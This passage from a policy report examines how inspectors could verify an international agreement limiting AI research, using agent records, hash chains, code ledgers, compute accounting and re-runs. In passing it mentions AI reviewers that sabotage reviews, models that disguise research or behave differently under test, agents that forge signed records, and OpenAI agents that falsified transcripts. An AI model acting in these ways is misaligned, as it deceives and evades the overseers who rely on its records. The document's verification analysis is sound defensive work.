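Accelerator logs can also reveal a large test without showing which techniques it uses. A developer could add a forbidden technique to a permitted training run, and chip usage would look as expected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict runs above 10²² operations to listed techniques, but an inspector would have to read the code to check. By then, the researchers would already know that the technique worked at small scale, and stopping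 the large run would not erase that knowledge.

The inspector could at least work backwards from the large run. If the run's code contains an unfamiliar technique, the developer almost certainly tried it in smaller experiments first, and the inspector can ask for the records of those experiments.

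## Keeping records for inspectors under an agreement to limit AI research

An inspector can rely on records of earlier experiments only if the developer has kept them and nobody has rewritten them since. Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including a requirement that developers keep such records. Many of the others don't involve a developer's records, because the people most determined to break an agreement would not keep records for an inspector.

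### The assumed agreement and who might break it

Scher assumes an agreement like *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Better methods let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so the draft also restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher takes no position on exactly which research to ban.

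The paper considers three kinds of violator. A state could run a secret project with good security and its own hidden data centers. An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is skilled, known to inspectors and generally law-abiding. Rogue academics and other small groups would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach. A record-keeping rule mainly affects the established developers, since the others would not declare themselves. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

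| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence gathering on known targets; intelligence gathering to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organizations (12) | AI-assisted code review; embedded auditors; employee-monitoring software; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements from staff; review of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping with disclosure on request; tests for unexplained gains in model ability; controlled workplaces |
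| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of inference content; review of training data; monitoring of chips for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
| Spread of technology (3) | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing their spread; keeping algorithms and data secret |

Scher orders each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Five of the 28, including the whole last group, would give countries more confidence that others were complying, though they are not verification in the usual sense.

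Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. A covert project could use one to test ideas and to run the AI models that generate the ideas and write the code. Intelligence agencies can watch the fairly small group of human experts as long as AI research needs them, but once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power. Better record-keeping by declared developers would not reveal a secret site, so Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find one.

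Declared records could still help inspectors detect a secret project if it used its discoveries in a large training run on a monitored cluster. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the run's code but no smaller experiments testing it in the developer's records, that could mean someone had tested it at an undeclared site.

### Three mechanisms that would use agent records

Under record-keeping with disclosure on request, a developer would keep an auditable record of important activities and hand over the parts that inspectors asked for. Scher's examples are meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads. Agent transcripts and experiment records would be natural additions. Scher considers this easier to introduce than full-time auditors inside the company, and probably more acceptable to developers, but expects it to give weaker evidence.

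Scher ranks embedded auditors second among the twelve mechanisms for declared organizations and record-keeping tenth. That order seems right, because an embedded auditor can talk to researchers and notice a team that nobody mentioned, while an inspector who requests records has to know what to ask for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Record-keeping might deserve a higher rank if agents do most of the research, because their transcripts cover far more of the work than meeting notes do in a laboratory run by people.

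Inspectors would also need to be able to read the records they received. The draft agreement describes a useful precedent, START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Each side had to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during tests, along with any playback equipment and formatting details the other side needed to interpret it. A similar rule for agent records might require documentation of the log format and the keys to encrypted reasoning, such as the blocks Codex receives.

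Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first for declared organizations. An AI system would screen all of a developer's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents. It would report only what mattered for compliance, such as that a file implements a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not need to see the code.

One difficulty is proving that the review covers the right code every time. Another is trusting the reviewing model, which could be incompetent, be tricked or deliberately sabotage the review. AI judges have also done better on narrow questions than on questions about a whole project, so a reviewer might notice a new algorithm in one file but miss one that an agent spread over many small edits.

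Monitoring inference content means running classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on everything that enters or leaves a model, including prompts, tool use and replies. This would capture more of an agent's planning than any other log. Many AI companies already scan their traffic for forbidden uses. Scher thinks they could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that the classifiers run on all the traffic. Users or models could also disguise the research. Because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if nearly every relevant cluster had the classifiers.

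Scher concludes that automated methods like these two would be the best way to monitor declared organizations, with people getting involved only when the software finds something. But in both methods, the software can examine only the code or traffic that reaches it.

### A hash chain with four entries

A developer can make its records hard to rewrite by linking them in a hash chain. The hash, or fingerprint, of each entry then depends on the hash before it as well as on the entry's own text:

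hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

H is the hash function, and even a small change to its input produces a completely different hash. The table applies this to the earlier learning-rate experiment, using invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones. The last column shows the result if someone later edits entry 2 to make the training job look like a routine test.

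| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:06, agent edits `train.py` | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | 14:09, agent submits training job 48213 | 7be0 | 19d5 |
| 3 | 14:33, agent reads a loss of 3.41 | c382 | e07a |
| 4 | 14:35, agent recommends a longer run | 05f9 | b64d |

Only entry 2 has new text, but the hashes of entries 3 and 4 also change. An inspector who received 05f9 that afternoon can recalculate the chain from the entries the developer hands over and will get b64d instead. With a full-length hash, the developer could not in practice find a different text that produced the same final hash.

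As with Fujimura's file hashes, only someone who already holds a hash from the chain can detect an edit, so the developer has to send out the latest hash regularly. If it does so once a day, it has up to a day to rewrite new entries. It can also delete entries from the end of the chain. If the last hash the inspector holds is c382, the developer can delete entry 4 undetected.

A digital signature shows who approved the record. The developer uses a private key to sign a hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. By signing 05f9, the developer commits itself to all four entries and cannot later claim that the inspector invented the hash. But whoever holds the private key can also sign a second, altered version, so the inspector still has to keep the first version. The developer should also keep the key out of the agents' reach, or an agent could sign false records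 in the developer's name.

### From a list of nuclear sites to a ledger of code

Scher suggests that an agreement could instead require a signed ledger of a developer's software code, which auditors could examine later. Scher's source for this idea is a paper on nuclear weapons, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018). The United States wants North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites early in any negotiation. North Korea has reason to refuse, because the United States could use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. Philippe and colleagues show how North Korea could commit to a complete list at the start and reveal the sites one at a time.

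A grid divides the map into 151,200 points. Each point has an entry that describes the site there or records that there is none. A program hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until only one hash, called the root, remains. North Korea hands over only the root. To reveal one site later while keeping the others secret, it provides that site's entry and the 18 other hashes needed to recalculate the root.

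In the example, an entry also contains two random numbers. One comes from North Korea and makes it impractical for the other side to guess the contents and test the guess against the hash. The other comes from the inspectors and proves that North Korea made the entry after receiving that number.

For AI research, each entry could hold one version of a code file or one experiment record. The developer would send inspectors the root every day, and its trade secrets would stay in the company until an inspector had reason to open a particular entry. A root could also help check that the code on the cluster matches the ledger entry that the reviewing model read. If it does not match, the review covered the wrong code.

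Philippe and colleagues do not expect cryptography to prove that the declaration is true or complete. Inspectors visit the revealed sites to confirm what is there. If they suspect an undeclared site, they name its coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry is empty, a special inspection follows.

This works because a map has a fixed number of places, whereas nobody can list every experiment a developer might have run. A ledger for AI research could come closer to a fixed list by having one entry per accelerator per hour, stating which job it ran. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 2.4 million entries a day, and opening one would take 22 other hashes. An inspector whose power meter showed a busy rack at 3 a.m. could then name an accelerator and an hour and ask to see the entry. Undeclared accelerators would still be missing.

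### False and missing entries

A hash protects a record only from changes made after someone calculates the hash. When some of OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts, a hash chain would have preserved the falsified versions, and a valid signature would have proved only that OpenAI's system had signed them.

Missing entries are just as hard to detect. If the framework never recorded an experiment, the hash chain has no gap, and an inspector who recalculates every hash will find no mistake. Evidence that the records are complete has to come from a count that somebody made without using the developer's records.

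### Accounting for 10,000 accelerator-hours

Inspectors can use a count of the total time that a data center's AI chips were busy. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this method compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

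Suppose that an inspector's own power and network sensors show 10,000 accelerator-hours of work in a week. The developer's agent records explain 9,200 of them:

10,000 − 9,200 = 800 hours, or 8% of the total

The inspector asks about the rest, and the developer provides evidence for most of it.

| Explanation | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Crashed jobs that restarted without a new record | 310 |
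| Jobs that staff started by hand | 240 |
| Hardware tests | 130 |
| Still unexplained | 120 |

The original gap of 8% was large enough to matter. An experiment of 10²¹ operations, enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, takes roughly 694 H100-hours. It would have fitted into the 800 missing hours but not the remaining 120.

However, a fixed percentage would be a bad standard. The final gap is 1.2%, but on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 1.2% of a day's work is 28,800 accelerator-hours, enough for about 41 such experiments. Inspectors of a large cluster would need to set the allowance in hours.

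The developer could also close the gap with false entries. If a permitted job took 100 hours but is recorded as taking 900, the totals match and 800 hours of other work are hidden. The comparison is even weaker if the figure of 10,000 comes from the developer's job scheduler, because the same administrators could change both that figure and the records.

### CPU work has no total to match

Suppose that an agent also spent 500 hours on CPUs cleaning data for a forbidden experiment, and the developer left this work out of the records. The sensors would still show 10,000 accelerator-hours and the records would still account for 9,200, so better accelerator logs would not reveal the omission.

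An inspector would need a separate count of CPU time, and the proposed agreements don't provide one. Scher and Thiergart would probably exclude data centers without AI chips from monitoring. The draft agreement places no limit on sales of ordinary advanced chips between member countries. It also asks members to avoid keeping computer hardware other than supporting equipment in the same facilities as AI chips. That makes the AI chips easier to monitor but could move much of the agents' other work to buildings that nobody inspects. Even with a full count of CPU-hours, it would be hard to tell how many went to research, since the same processors also run databases, websites and payroll.

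The agent's model calls do use accelerators. If they run on declared chips, their time belongs in the 10,000 hours, and a missing transcript could show up as unexplained inference time. But a server handles many requests at once, so the developer could easily attribute the agent's time to customers' requests.

### Re-running experiments

An inspector can check for false entries by choosing some experiments and rerunning them. The developer supplies the code, data, settings and starting checkpoint, and the inspector checks whether the result and running time match the record. This would expose a 900-hour entry for a job that takes 100 hours.

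Suppose that the 9,200 recorded hours came from 500 experiments of equal length and that ten of the records are false. A random sample of 50 experiments has about a 65% chance of including at least one false record. Re-running the sample would take 920 accelerator-hours, a tenth of the original work. The inspector could reduce this further by repeating only part of each experiment. The inspector should choose that part after the developer has committed to the record, so that the developer cannot prepare one honest section for the test.

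Rerunning the recorded code confirms only that it produces the recorded result. It cannot reveal an experiment that has no record, and someone still has to decide whether the code contains a forbidden method. Rerunning the agent itself is not a reliable check, because the model may take different steps the second time. Even the same training code can give slightly different results on the same chips, so the inspector has to allow some difference, which a dishonest developer might exploit.

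Where the re-run happens also matters, because the developer will not want its code on a rival country's computers and the inspector will not trust the developer's own. Scher and Thiergart propose a data center that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also want small clusters that both sides can secure. They say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is an open research problem.

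### Comparing records with released products

Scher suggests checking records against things the developer cannot easily hide, such as its product releases. If the records show six months of minor bug fixes but the next model is far better at mathematics, the records are probably incomplete.

This check takes few resources but is imprecise. Researchers still can't predict well how a given amount of computing power, data and algorithmic improvement will change a model's abilities, so it is hard to tell which gains these factors don't explain. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests and may behave differently during them. Scher therefore regards a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof. The check would also miss a discovery that a developer kept out of its products, because there would be nothing to compare.

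### Trade secrets, staff privacy and surveillance

Agent records contain much of what a competitor would most like to know, including which ideas failed. Their theft could also defeat the purpose of the agreement, because someone with a leading developer's complete experiment records could skip years of forbidden research. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect.

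The draft agreement requires inspectors to protect confidential information, but it also requires its technical body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American company that sent its transcripts to that body would in effect be sending them to the Chinese government. The conflict is smaller if the raw records stay at the company and only hashes and findings leave. This is a strong argument for a ledger and for automated code review, despite their other weaknesses.

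Staff would lose some privacy as well. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and workplaces that ban personal phones. Scher expects fewer legal and ethical objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of people, which is a reason to rely more on agent records and less on software that watches employees. But transcripts contain what staff typed to the agents, which can include personal matters or complaints about colleagues, and an agent with access to email may copy other people's messages into its context.

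Inference monitoring could do the most harm outside the companies. To be reliable, it would have to cover nearly every cluster that can run a capable model, and so the private conversations of a great many people. A government could use the same classifiers to look for political opponents. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programs much less open to abuse.

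Baker and colleagues would reduce these dangers by limiting verification to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips in use for several months. An eight-chip experiment that lasts less than four days is far below that threshold. To catch it, inspectors would have to give up this limit, which is one of the proposal's main safeguards.

### Chip logs and inspections in earlier proposals

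Most earlier work focuses on large training runs and hidden data centers. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, from satellite images to audits of documents at AI companies. They expect that visits to a data center could reveal unauthorized training only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. Without one, inspectors could count the machines but would not know what the machines had been used for before the visit.

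| Proposal | Use of chip logs | Use of inspections and people |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Activity logs to support data-center visits; chips that automatically report forbidden use | Visits to data centers, chip factories and developers, with interviews, document audits and possibly code review |
| Scher and Thiergart | A registry of chip activity, with partial re-running | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras; whistleblowers and interviews |
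| Baker and colleagues | Logs from security features in the chips, with network taps and power sensors as separate checks | Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence |

Baker and colleagues deal with the trust problem most thoroughly. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone, so an error in the chip logs need not make the whole system fail. They admit that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. Whistleblower programs and interviews would need much less preparation.

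Under these proposals, inspectors would use chip logs mainly to check how much computing took place and whether it matches what the operator declared. Wasil and colleagues also mention audits of training transcripts, but in this field "training transcript" usually means the record of how a developer trained a model, not the log of an agent's work. Under the agreement proposed in Scher's 2026 paper, inspectors would also check what the research was about, which requires code, experiment logs and the content of model calls. Agent records are therefore more useful under Scher's agreement than under one that limits only the size of training runs.

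### Outside auditors in December 2026

No agreement to limit AI research exists, and current American policy is much more modest. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

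The accord had no deadlines until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

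The published commitments do not give the auditors a right to see agent transcripts, experiment records or cluster logs. Each company may be able to decide on that access in its contract with the auditor it hires. An auditor examining safety controls might well ask for some transcripts, for example to test whether a monitor catches dangerous actions. But the accord sets no limit on AI research, so even an auditor with full access would have none to check. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators promises more access than the accord does, though when METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company kept the right to redact the evidence.

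In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, an American policy research organization, responded with 23 recommendations. It proposes that government and industry form a consortium to build and test verification technology, including a data center whose activity outsiders could fully verify. It also wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before either country decides whether to limit research.
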